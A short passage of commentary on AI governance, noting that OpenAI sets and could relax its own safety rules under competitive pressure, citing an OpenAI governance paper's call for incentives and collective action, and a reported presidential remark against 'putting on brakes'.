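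OpenAI still sets these rules itself and can relax them if a competitor pulls ahead. The company seems aware of this. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asks for both government interventions that "shift incentives" and collective action by the leading developers. But President Trump told reporters in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".
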